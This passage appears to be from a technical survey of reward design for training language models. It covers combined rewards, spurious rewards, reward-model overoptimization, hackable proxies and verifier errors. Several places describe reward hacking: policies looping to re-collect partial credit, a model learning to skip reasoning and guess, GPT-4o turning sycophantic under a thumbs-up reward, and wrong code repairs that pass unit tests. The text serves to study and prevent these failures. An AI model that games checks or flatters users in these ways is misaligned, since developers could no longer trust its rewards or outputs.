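Most terms in current recipes have no such guarantee, and the way ordinary GRPO calculates advantages explains why. It gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, based on the rollout's total reward. A potential-based term adds the same amount to every total in the group, so subtracting the group mean removes it. Such a term can help only if the algorithm gives credit to individual steps. Any term that changes an ordinary GRPO update must therefore give different totals to different responses, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

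Adding a bonus for short responses can train a model to be less accurate. Suppose a model solves a problem 60% of the time with long reasoning and 45% of the time with short reasoning. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, long reasoning has the higher average reward. If every short response also receives 0.2, short reasoning averages 0.65 and long reasoning 0.60, so training favours the less accurate method. Giving the bonus only to correct answers fixes this case, because short reasoning then averages 0.45 × 1.2 = 0.54. But if short reasoning succeeded 55% of the time, it would average 0.66 even with this restriction, and training would again favour the less accurate method.

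Developers often add a penalty when they find such a loophole. When Clay and colleagues gave partial credit for intermediate results, they subtracted 0.3 from the reward for unsuccessful rollouts that looped, because policies tend to repeat early steps to collect the credit again.

### Adding signals to a working reward

Liu and colleagues ran one of the more direct tests of adding a reward signal. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on 24,000 programming problems with two rewards, one for the share of tests passed and one for staying within the length limit if all the tests passed. They then added a third reward, for code that ran without errors, and repeated the training.

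| Problem set | Tests passed before training | Summed, 2 rewards | Summed, 3 rewards | Separate, 2 rewards | Separate, 3 rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apps | 28.1% | 67.2% | 68.1% | 68.3% | 67.8% |
| CodeContests | 47.3% | 63.2% | 65.6% | 65.8% | 65.6% |
| Codeforces | 46.5% | 68.1% | 69.5% | 71.2% | 69.4% |
| Taco | 28.1% | 45.1% | 44.4% | 48.4% | 45.1% |

With separate normalisation, the third reward reduced the share of programs that crashed or failed to compile on every set, as intended, for example from 13.2% to 2.5% on CodeContests. But the share of tests passed fell slightly on all four sets. With summed rewards, the share of tests passed rose on three sets and fell on one. The third reward changed this share by between −3.3 and +2.4 points, whereas the first two had raised it by 16 to 40 points.

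The tool-calling scores from Olaleye and colleagues also show that the number of rewards is a poor predictor of the gain. Every run used the same held-out prompts. The score was about 0.48 with rewards for accuracy and format. When the researchers added a reward for length, it fell to 0.40 with summed rewards and 0.45 with separately normalised ones. Adding a fourth reward, for a complete function call, raised the score to about 0.52 with both methods. What each reward measured evidently mattered more than how many there were, although the four-reward scores come from only two runs per method.

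The signals in this experiment also overlapped heavily, because the format, length and structure rewards were all zero whenever the accuracy reward was zero. With four signals, this overlap accounted for 57% of the variance of the combined score across the batch. A reward with four terms can therefore contain much less information than four independent signals would.

Olaleye and colleagues tried to correct for the overlap by transforming the signals so they no longer correlated. But for two signals with weights a and b, where a is larger, the correction gives the second signal a negative weight once their correlation exceeds 2ab/(a² + b²). With weights of 1 and 0.3, this happens above a correlation of 0.55. On a set of mathematics problems where correctness and format had a correlation of about 0.98, the format score fell from 0.67 to 0.13 during training, although its chosen weight was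 positive.

### Searching for a better reward

*Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad, 2026) describes an automated search for better rewards, with the model and task held constant. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. Every run used three basic rewards, two for format and one for the answer. Over five rounds, the language model Kimi K2 wrote 50 additional rewards as short programs, and each new round started from a ranking of the earlier results. The researchers trained the model for 500 steps with each candidate, then tried combinations of the best ones.

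| Rewards added to the basic three | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8% | 0.609 |
| Best single reward | 64.9% | 0.787 |
| Top three | 58.5% | 0.738 |
| Five, one from each round | 66.0% | 0.795 |
| Top ten | 64.8% | 0.787 |
| Five at random | 2.4% | 0.047 |

F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that combines how often the model's answers were right with how often it answered in the required format.

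Adding the best single reward raised accuracy by 21 points. The best set of five raised it only 1.1 points more, and ten rewards did no better than one. Most of the candidates did not help. In the first round, the average F1 was 0.596, slightly lower than with no added reward.

The best single reward counted lines of reasoning and gave full marks for three or more. It never checked the answer, though one of the basic rewards did. Ahmadi and colleagues checked whether the model was padding its responses. Correct responses had more lines than wrong ones (6.5 against 5.5 on average) and a higher share of lines with arithmetic, so the model was probably not just inserting empty lines.

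Some of the 21 points may reflect better formatting rather than better mathematics. The accuracy figures count an answer only if it appears between the right markers. When the researchers accepted a number anywhere in the response, the top-three combination's accuracy rose from 58.5% to 67.7% and its disadvantage disappeared. They don't report this score for the basic rewards alone. They also chose the winning rewards by their scores on the test set, which makes the winners look better than they would on new problems.

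Ahmadi and colleagues argue that the collapse with five random rewards shows the value of ranking the candidates. But they drew only one random set, and it included the worst of the 50 candidates. That reward gave five points for a correct answer after at most 30 words of reasoning, with smaller bonuses for longer correct reasoning. The model learned to write almost no reasoning and then guess. This shows that one harmful term can overwhelm seven others, but it is little evidence about how a typical random set would perform. It also shows the limits of gates, since this reward gave points only for correct answers.

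### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version began to flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI started to withdraw the update three days later and explained the failure in a May 2025 post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

According to OpenAI, the update added a reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company thought this signal was often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

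If the total reward is normalised, adding a signal can weaken an existing one even if nobody reduces the existing signal's weight. Suppose a reward consists of one signal with a standard deviation of 1, and a developer adds an unrelated second signal with the same standard deviation. The sum has a standard deviation of √2, so dividing the sum by √2 reduces the first signal's contribution to 71% of what it was. If one signal rewards flattery and the other penalises it, the new signal also directly counteracts the old one. OpenAI has not published its reward formula, so this is only one possible mechanism.

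OpenAI's standard evaluations and its tests with a small group of users both looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy and launched the update anyway. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that the combination may have caused the problem. It has published no experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs signal, so it is plausible but unconfirmed that adding the signal did harm.

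### Random and wrong rewards

Rewards that don't favour correct answers can still produce large gains in some models. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics, with several different rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 29.1 points with correct rewards, 21.4 with random rewards and 24.1 with rewards for incorrect answers only. The random and incorrect-answer rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models, and sometimes made them worse.

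Random rewards can still steer training, even though no response scores better than another on average. Shao and colleagues trace this effect to a limit that GRPO puts on each update. The algorithm typically stops pushing a token's probability up once it is 20% above its old value, or down once it is 20% below. A token with a probability of 2% therefore stops rising at 2.4%. A token at 85% has an upper limit of 102%, which it can't reach, so only its lower limit applies. As a result, the random pushes don't cancel out, and training favours tokens that were already likely.

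This Qwen model already tended to write out Python code while reasoning, even though it had no way to run it. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers containing code from about 65% to more than 90%. Answers with code were more often correct, so the increase improved the model's accuracy.

Another explanation is contamination, meaning that the model had already seen the test problems in pretraining. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem's text. The model reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. It never did so on problems published after its release. The researchers then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised, and only correct rewards produced steady gains on them.

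The two explanations are compatible. If training makes already likely answers more likely, and the likely answer to a familiar problem is a memorised correct one, then random rewards will raise the score without the model learning any mathematics.

Clay and colleagues tested whether the effect also depends on the training prompts. They gave every response a random reward between 0 and 1. With 100 mathematics prompts, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on mathematics tests, as in the earlier work. With 10,000 general chat prompts, it barely improved on one test and got worse on the other.

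Training OLMo 3 with random rewards after supervised fine-tuning lowered its scores. With 10,000 prompts covering mathematics, code and instructions, its scores in mathematics, general knowledge and instruction following collapsed after about 400 steps. With 100 mathematics prompts, the damage was mostly confined to mathematics. Its GSM8K score fell from 86% to about 32%, while its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from about 65% to 62%.

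Clay and colleagues conclude that training on a narrow set of prompts makes a model more certain of what it already tends to say, which helps if those answers are right and hurts if they are wrong. This explanation fits Qwen's results better than OLMo's. OLMo already scored 86% on GSM8K, so it should have become more certain of mostly correct answers, unless it was usually wrong on the 100 training problems, which may have been much harder. The narrow and broad sets also differed in size and source, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of breadth.

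### When does the reward deserve the credit?

To credit a gain to a reward, researchers need to train the same starting model on the same prompts, with the same number of rollouts and steps and equal care in tuning, and change only the reward. They also need a control run with random rewards to show how much the score changes when training provides no useful feedback. Shao and colleagues found that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by more than 21 points. If a new reward raised the score by 25 points, a developer who compared it only with the starting model would credit the reward with all 25, even though the gain over random rewards was less than four.

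Researchers also need to measure something other than the training reward. In experiments by Olaleye and colleagues, the correction for overlapping signals earned a higher training reward than separate normalisation in all ten paired runs with three or four signals. But its held-out scores were no better than those of separate normalisation with three signals, and about 0.03 lower with four.

Several runs are necessary because many reported differences are small. When Ahmadi and colleagues repeated their best combination with three random seeds, accuracy ranged from 62.7% to 66.0%. With that much noise, a difference of one or two points between single runs is weak evidence. To credit a particular signal within a larger reward, researchers should remove it and keep the rest, because adding signals in sequence confuses the effect of having more signals with the effect of what each one rewards.

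Finally, the gain should appear in more than one model family and on problems written after the models' release. Liu and colleagues trained only models from the Qwen family, including the 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter R1 models, which DeepSeek built on Qwen models. Olaleye and colleagues also used Qwen. Much of the evidence on combining rewards therefore comes from the family in which random rewards are known to produce gains.

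## How far can a model be trained against an imperfect reward model?

When a policy is trained against a learned reward model, its answers usually improve at first and then get worse, which is called overoptimization. When the decline begins depends on the quality of the reward model and on how far the policy has moved from its starting point. That distance also limits how much the policy can gain from a perfect reward.

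### A limit for any reward

Take a reward between 0 and 1. When training changes the policy, some responses gain probability and others lose the same total amount, T. The expected reward rises most if every response that gained probability earns 1 and every response that lost it earns 0. Even then it rises only by T. By a standard result called Pinsker's inequality, T is at most √(KL/2), so

expected reward after training − expected reward before ≤ √(KL/2)

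*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) applies this bound to best-of-N sampling, where the KL divergence from the original model is at most ln N − (N − 1)/N. For best-of-16, that is ln 16 − 15/16, or about 1.84 nats, so the gain is at most √0.92, or 0.96. The largest gain that best-of-16 can actually produce, with any reward between 0 and 1, is about 0.78. This happens when a model answers correctly 17% of the time and a perfect verifier picks from 16 attempts, which raises the success rate to 95%.

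At 2 nats or more, the bound is at least 1 and rules nothing out. The starting success rate gives a sharper limit. The policy in the earlier example, which went from 1% to 60% correct, had to move at least 2.1 nats. Reaching 100% would take at least ln 100, or 4.6 nats.

These limits concern only how far the policy moves, so they apply to the true reward whichever score is used in training. Training on a useless proxy could move the policy the same 1.84 nats without increasing the true reward.

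### The overoptimization experiment of 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how much of the possible gain an imperfect reward model delivers. Asking people to judge every policy would have cost too much, so a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model from InstructGPT stood in for human judges. It scored 100,000 pairs of responses, and the higher-scoring response in each pair was labelled as preferred. The researchers used 90,000 of these pairs to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 policy against each proxy, without a KL penalty, and tracked the gold score.

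One test question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 answers, the 12-million-parameter proxy ranked "A sponge" highest, scoring it at 0.23, while the gold model scored it at 0.48. Its top choice of 100 was a description of a tornado (proxy 0.90, gold −0.34). Its top choice of 30,000 described a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. The gold model therefore makes mistakes too, and the experiment does not capture the gap between its scores and what people want.

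Averaged over many questions, the gold scores followed smooth curves. With d for the square root of the KL divergence and R for the gain in gold score, the researchers found

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the method and the proxy. A larger α means faster gains, and a larger β means an earlier decline. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The formula for reinforcement learning cannot hold very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite, but it fit the data better than the alternatives they tried.

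Some later accounts confuse the two forms. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), for example, gives the best-of-n form for reinforcement learning as well, which makes the decline after the peak look too steep.

### Where the true reward peaks

The gain peaks where the slope of the curve is zero.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | α − 2βd | α − β − β log d |
| Value of d at the peak | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
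| Gain at the peak | α²/(4β) | β × exp(α/β − 1) |
| KL at which the whole gain has gone | 4 times the KL at the peak | 7.4 times the KL at the peak |

With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = 2, or 4 nats, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 samples. The gain there is 1 standard deviation of the gold score. It falls to 0.75 at 9 nats, and at 16 nats the selected answers are no better than the original model's.

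With a larger reward model, the peak comes later and is higher. Gao and colleagues found that, in reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for reward models of every size, while β fell smoothly as size increased. If α is 1 and β falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the peak moves from 7.4 nats to 20 and the gain there rises from 1.36 to 1.79. A modest improvement in the reward model can therefore allow much longer training.

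More preference data also raised the gold score, but α and β did not follow a simple pattern. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. Training once on four times as many comparisons helped, but repeating the same comparisons four times did not.

The policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than the one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher score, but it did not overoptimise sooner. Both policies' scores peaked at almost the same KL. The researchers tested only these two sizes.

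They also added a KL penalty to reinforcement learning, which stopped the policy earlier on the same curve but did not raise the gold score at any given distance. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

Random errors alone don't explain why the gold score falls. Suppose the true reward and the noise are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and equal variance, and the proxy score is their sum. Among responses with a proxy score of 4, the average true reward is 2. This noise halves the gain, but responses with higher proxy scores still have higher true rewards on average. For the true reward to fall, the proxy's errors must get worse as the policy produces responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. For instance, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and then give high scores to absurdly long ones.

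### What later work confirmed and changed

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that the same pattern appears across alignment methods and model sizes. It also affects direct preference optimization, which trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model. There, the decline can begin before the model has finished one pass through the training data.

KL is a less reliable measure of overoptimization than the smooth curves suggest. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moves a policy much further than best-of-n for the same improvement, so the two methods have different safe distances. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) also reports a difference between model sizes. Under an objective with no penalty for leaving the reference model, a 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimized severely at a KL that a smaller and a larger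 model from the same family had reached without immediate collapse. Ordinary RLHF with a KL penalty stayed stable, which suggests that the penalty may sometimes do more than stop training early.

The role of data became clearer in September 2026. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit on the gain from M comparisons and a KL budget of K:

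gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true reward across responses, and p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The part with K resembles the bound at the start of this section, but applies to normally distributed rewards. The part with M comes from counting the responses in the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so the policy can't do better on average than picking the best of those 2pM. The best of m normal draws is at most about σ√(2 log m) above average.

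Under this formula, more data raises the limit very slowly. Increasing the number of relevant responses from 1,000 to 100,000 raises the limit from 3.7 to 4.8 standard deviations, or by 29%. The formula also suggests a KL budget of about log(pM), because a larger budget brings little benefit and risks overoptimization.

To test the formula, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. But log M alone explained 99.0%, so for that proxy the experiment shows strongly diminishing returns but doesn't settle the exact formula. The researchers added data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons each, so they can't separate the effect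 of more comparisons from that of more varied prompts. They tested best-of-N and a reweighting of sampled answers that imitates ideal reinforcement learning, but did not train a policy or use human labels.

The theory explains why gains run out better than it explains why they reverse. In the construction that comes close to the limit, the proxy score is the best possible estimate of the true reward given the comparisons, so further optimisation against it stops helping but does no harm. The reversal in real experiments must therefore come from reward models that estimate the true reward less accurately than their data allows.

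### Can any proxy be safe to optimise without limit?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if switching to a policy with a higher expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot cleans each room fully or not at all. Any plan that beats another on this proxy then leads by at least 1 point, and the unrewarded kitchen can at most cancel that lead.

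This safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic half the time and otherwise cleans nothing, while another always cleans only the kitchen. The proxy scores the first policy higher, 0.5 to 0, but the owner prefers the second, 1 to 0.5.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a proxy reward is unhackable only if it ranks every policy as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is constant. A proxy is unhackable if no change of policy can raise it while lowering the true reward. Expected reward is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state, so if two non-constant rewards rank any policies differently, small shifts in probability can raise one while lowering the other. The theorem is relevant to language models because they are stochastic policies.

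However, this is a worst-case result. The definition requires agreement over every possible policy, including policies that no training run would reach, and it makes no distinction between a tiny loss of true reward and a disastrous one. The researchers acknowledge that their definition is conservative. If the number of possible policies is finite, some useful unhackable proxies always exist.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a weaker standard, which requires only that the proxy correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning. They define hacking as optimising the proxy in a way that leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. They prove that optimising a correlated proxy, minus a suitable penalty for moving away from the base policy, guarantees a minimum improvement in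 the true reward. The penalty can be weaker when the correlation is stronger. An imperfect proxy can therefore be safe to optimise within a limited distance of the base policy, even though almost none is safe without that limit.

### When does a KL penalty fail?

A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves on average, but the average can stay small even when a few rare responses change a lot. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that whether this matters depends on how often the proxy reward contains very large errors, where the error is the proxy reward minus the true reward. An error is heavy-tailed if its probability falls more slowly than any exponential as its size increases.

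Suppose that errors in the proxy reward have a heavy-tailed distribution, with a probability of 1/t³ that an error exceeds t. Errors above 1,000 then occur in one response in a billion. A policy that produces such responses once in a thousand times raises its average proxy reward by more than 1, but its KL divergence from the original policy is only about 0.013 nats. If it instead produces errors above a million once in a million times, the proxy reward still rises by more than 1 and the KL divergence falls to about 0.00003 nats. Its true reward stays close to where it started, because nearly all its responses are unchanged.

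If the probability of an error above t were e⁻ᵗ instead, producing errors above 1,000 one time in a thousand would add about 1 nat of KL divergence, enough for the penalty to discourage the change. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty leads to ever higher true reward.

Two open reward models showed little sign of heavy tails. Scores for ordinary text looked roughly normal, and only one test, on random tokens, gave an ambiguous result. A search for token sequences with extreme scores also found little to exploit. Using the best sequence in 1% of responses would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03 while adding more than 13 nats of KL divergence. The search could not cover every possible sequence, however, and the theorem shows only that harmful policies with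 low KL divergence exist, which training may never find.

A reward between 0 and 1 rules out this failure, because the first bound in this section allows little gain at a small KL. A verifier's pass-or-fail score therefore can't fail this way, though it can fail in others. GRPO also limits the effect of one extreme score, because in a group of eight rollouts no advantage can exceed √7 (about 2.65), however large the raw reward. Laidlaw and colleagues instead base the penalty on χ² divergence, which grows with the ratio of new to old probability rather than its logarithm. In the example with errors above 1,000, the χ² divergence is about 1,000, while the KL is 0.013.

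The weakest part of the reassuring result is its assumption that the error is independent of quality. If the error had been light-tailed and independent, Gao and colleagues should not have seen the true reward fall. Kwa and colleagues think the errors in that experiment probably depended on quality, so that the responses the proxy overrated most also tended to be bad. They can't rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the open ones they tested.

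### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs it ranks correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that accuracy can be a poor guide to how quickly a policy improves.

If a reward model ranks every pair of responses correctly but gives nearly the same score to everything the policy is likely to write, the policy receives almost no signal. "What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?" measures this signal by the reward variance, the variance of the scores across the policy's own responses to a prompt. It proves that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. A policy can therefore improve faster with a very inaccurate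 reward model than with a perfectly accurate one, if the inaccurate model gives one good response a much higher score than everything else.

The researchers tested this on a 2.8-billion-parameter model, with a strong reward model serving as the true reward. They put all the rewards on the same overall scale to make the variances comparable.

| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses | Accuracy on responses from an existing dataset |
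|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy trained on the policy's own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy trained on the existing dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, with the differences compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed reward ranked everything correctly, but training on it raised the true reward much more slowly than training on the less accurate proxies. For the first couple of passes over the data, training on a proxy worked better than training on the true reward. After one pass, the correlation between reward variance and the gain in true reward was 0.83. A measure that combined variance with accuracy reached 0.94, but both correlations are based on only a handful of reward models.

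The result is mostly about how quickly a model learns. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and sometimes fell. Models trained with accurate reward models also tended to reach a given true reward at a lower KL divergence. A reward with low variance is slow to learn from, but inaccuracy limits how far training can go before it does harm. In best-of-N sampling, which only ranks finished answers, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

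Two simplifications limit the theory. All the proofs assume exact gradients, and the proof that accuracy can mislead also assumes that each possible response has its own adjustable score, which is not true of a real language model. GRPO's normalisation within each group would also undo a uniform compression of the rewards, but Razin and colleagues report that the practical implications hold for GRPO.

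The best reward model also depends on the policy. Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models, and no single reward model was best for all of them. One produced the highest reward variance for every policy and the largest rise in proxy reward, but the true reward rose less because the reward model was too inaccurate. A developer therefore can't use a public ranking of reward models by accuracy to determine which one will work best for a particular policy.

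### How far do annotators agree?

Reward models learn from the judgments of people who disagree with each other. InstructGPT's contractors agreed 72.6% of the time, and such disagreement limits how accurately any reward model can predict a single person's choice.

Suppose that two contractors choose independently and that each picks the more popular response with probability q. They make the same choice with probability q² + (1 − q)², so an agreement rate of 72.6% implies that q is about 84%. If all comparisons are equally hard, even a reward model that always predicts the more popular response can match only 84% of individual choices. If some comparisons are obvious and the rest are coin tosses, the same agreement rate implies a limit of about 73%. The true limit probably lies in between. A reward model with a measured accuracy of 75% could therefore be close to the limit or well below it.

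Random disagreement does less harm than you might expect from these figures, because errors in many labels tend to cancel. Aouad and colleagues repeated their experiment with simulated noise that reversed 33.6% of the labels. The peak reward still rose roughly in proportion to the square root of log M, though the fit was slightly worse.

More labels can't remove a bias that annotators share. If most people prefer flattering answers, a larger dataset will only teach the reward model this preference more precisely. Some disagreement among annotators reflects real differences in what people want, and a single score has to favour some people's preferences over others'.

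### Can developers move the limit?

The experiments support the view that a fixed learned reward model caps the gains from RLHF, however much compute developers use. But developers can replace or correct the reward model during training, and they can choose when to stop.

Fresh labels address the main cause of decline, which is that the policy drifts away from the responses the reward model learned from. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If training covers the distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model trained on fresh labels for each, the total gain is

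R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

With α = 1, β = 0.5 and d = 2.72, one round gives a gain of 1.36 and four rounds give 3.24. If training continues to the new peak, four rounds would give four times the original peak gain. The researchers point out that this can't hold forever, and they didn't test it. The estimate assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances from different rounds add up. Fresh labels also don't reduce the losses to random noise, which are part of α.

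*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a method for correcting an existing proxy reward instead of building a new one. It proves, under its assumptions, that the best policy for the corrected proxy is no worse in true reward than the reference policy, but it does not guarantee a large gain.

Ensembles, which combine the scores of several reward models, can cancel errors that the models don't share. Aouad and colleagues cite work by Coste, Eisenstein and others in which ensembles reduced overoptimization, but ensembles "do not eliminate reward hacking", according to the title of Eisenstein's 2023 paper. Reward models trained on the same preferences will probably share many of their errors. Razin and colleagues suggest that using several reward models may also make it less likely that all of a policy's responses get nearly the same score.

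Developers can also optimize less aggressively. Aminian and colleagues studied a version of best-of-N that picks a sample at random, with higher-scoring samples more likely to be chosen, instead of always taking the top one. This method reduced overoptimization, especially when the proxy reward model was poor.

Early stopping is the simplest of these measures, but it requires an estimate of where the peak lies. The proxy score keeps rising after the peak, so developers need fresh human judgements or another measure that training doesn't use. Early stopping also doesn't raise the limit. DeepSeek similarly restricted training against preference rewards by using them only late in R1's final stage.

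## How much error in an automatic checker can training tolerate?

Verifiers, like learned reward models, make mistakes. A policy can learn nearly as well from a verifier that makes random mistakes as from a perfect one, and in some experiments this held even when the verifier was wrong 30% of the time. But a verifier that is almost always right at the start can ruin a training run if the policy can learn to trigger its mistakes.

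### How answer matchers and unit tests err

A false negative is a correct response that the verifier rejects, and a false positive is a wrong response that it accepts. In their preprint review, *Checking the Checkers*, independent researchers Gupta and Joshi (2026) collected rates of both errors from 58 studies.

Programs that compare a final answer with a reference answer mostly err by rejecting correct answers. In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers they accept are correct, but they reject 7% to 14% of correct answers. On general science questions, they reject 42% to 65% of correct answers. One audit of 226,000 rejected responses found that 38.5% were correct, and most of these differed from the reference only in language, formatting or notation.

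A checker's settings can greatly change how many correct answers it accepts. Four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of rewritten but equivalent answers. Answer matchers also accept some wrong answers. One checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or more, probably because it allowed a small relative error.

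Unit tests more often accept wrong programs than reject correct ones, because a few tests can't cover every possible mistake. When researchers expanded the tests for HumanEval, a set of programming problems, by a factor of 80, models' measured success fell by up to 29%. On 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to repair real software projects, an automated attacker found a wrong repair that passed the tests.

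Tests and formal proof checkers can also produce wrong rewards. When language models wrote the tests for software repairs, 61.9% of the tests were defective and rejected the reference repair. A formal proof checker confirms only that a proof establishes the formal statement, so a valid proof can still earn an undeserved reward if someone translated the original problem incorrectly.

### Why the sign of J sets the direction of learning

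Youden's J combines the two kinds of error into one number. It is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts (the true-positive rate, or TPR) minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts (the false-positive rate, or FPR). A perfect verifier has a J of 1, and one that ignores the answer has a J of 0. Gupta and Joshi report measurements of two verifiers on MATH-500:

| Verifier | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | TPR | J |
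|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 10.4% | 0% | 0.896 | 0.90 |
| Language model | 16.2% | 33.6% | 0.838 | 0.50 |

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show how J affects training with GRPO. Take one prompt, and let p be the probability that the policy answers it wrongly. The verifier then accepts a share q of all answers:

q = TPR × (1 − p) + FPR × p = TPR − J × p

With σ for the standard deviation of the rewards, √(q(1 − q)), a correct answer has an average advantage of (TPR − q)/σ and a wrong answer has one of (FPR − q)/σ. The difference between them is

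(TPR − FPR)/σ = J/σ

If J is positive, correct answers have the higher average advantage and training makes them more likely. If J is negative, training makes wrong answers more likely. If J is zero, the updates have no consistent direction. With η for the learning rate, the full equation is

rate of change of p = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

Everything on the right except J is positive or zero, so J alone determines the direction.

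A simpler process shows why a poor verifier can still produce a good policy. Suppose a model answers correctly 10% of the time, the language-model verifier filters its answers, and developers train the model to imitate those that pass. Each round multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the verifier's true-positive rate divided by its false-positive rate (TPR/FPR), or about 2.5. Accuracy rises to 22% after one round, 41% after two and 91% after five. Sampling more answers in a single round would not raise accuracy above 22%.

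Rad and colleagues conclude that random errors affect the rate of learning and not its eventual result. They estimate that training with a J of 0.5 takes about twice as many steps. But σ also depends on the verifier's errors, so the slowdown varies during training. The equation gives these speeds for the two verifiers, as a share of the speed with a perfect one:

| Share of the policy's answers that are wrong | Rule-based checker | Language model |
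|---|---|---|
| 90% | 94% | 31% |
| 50% | 90% | 51% |
| 10% | 68% | 37% |
| 1% | 28% | 13% |

False positives do the most harm when the policy is usually wrong, because the verifier then accepts more wrong answers than correct ones. False negatives do the most harm when the policy is usually right, because most of the rejected answers are then correct. With a perfect verifier, ten times as much training eventually cuts the error rate by a factor of 100, but with any false negatives the factor is only ten.

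The conclusion assumes that errors are random, so that every wrong answer has the same chance of passing each time. The policy must also already produce some correct answers, because the rate of change is zero when p is 1, and training must continue as long as necessary. With a KL penalty, even unlimited training doesn't match the result of a perfect verifier, because the policy settles at a level of accuracy that depends on J.

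### Random errors in practice

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python problems with different amounts of artificial noise. After two passes through the data, accuracy on held-out problems had risen when J was positive and fallen when it was negative. However, Gupta and Joshi report that with J at 0.3, accuracy ended at 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, compared with 20.8% for clean rewards. Accuracy moved in the predicted direction, but the noisy runs did not reach the accuracy achieved with clean rewards within the training budget.

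Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found a smaller loss. They trained Qwen3-8B on MBPP, a set of simple Python problems with three tests each, and reversed every test result in randomly chosen groups of rollouts. The model's score, roughly the share of tests it passed, was 0.487 before training and 0.890 after training with clean rewards. Reversing up to 20% of groups lowered the trained model's score by less than 1 point and reversing 30% lowered it by 2 points, but the loss was much larger at 40% and above.

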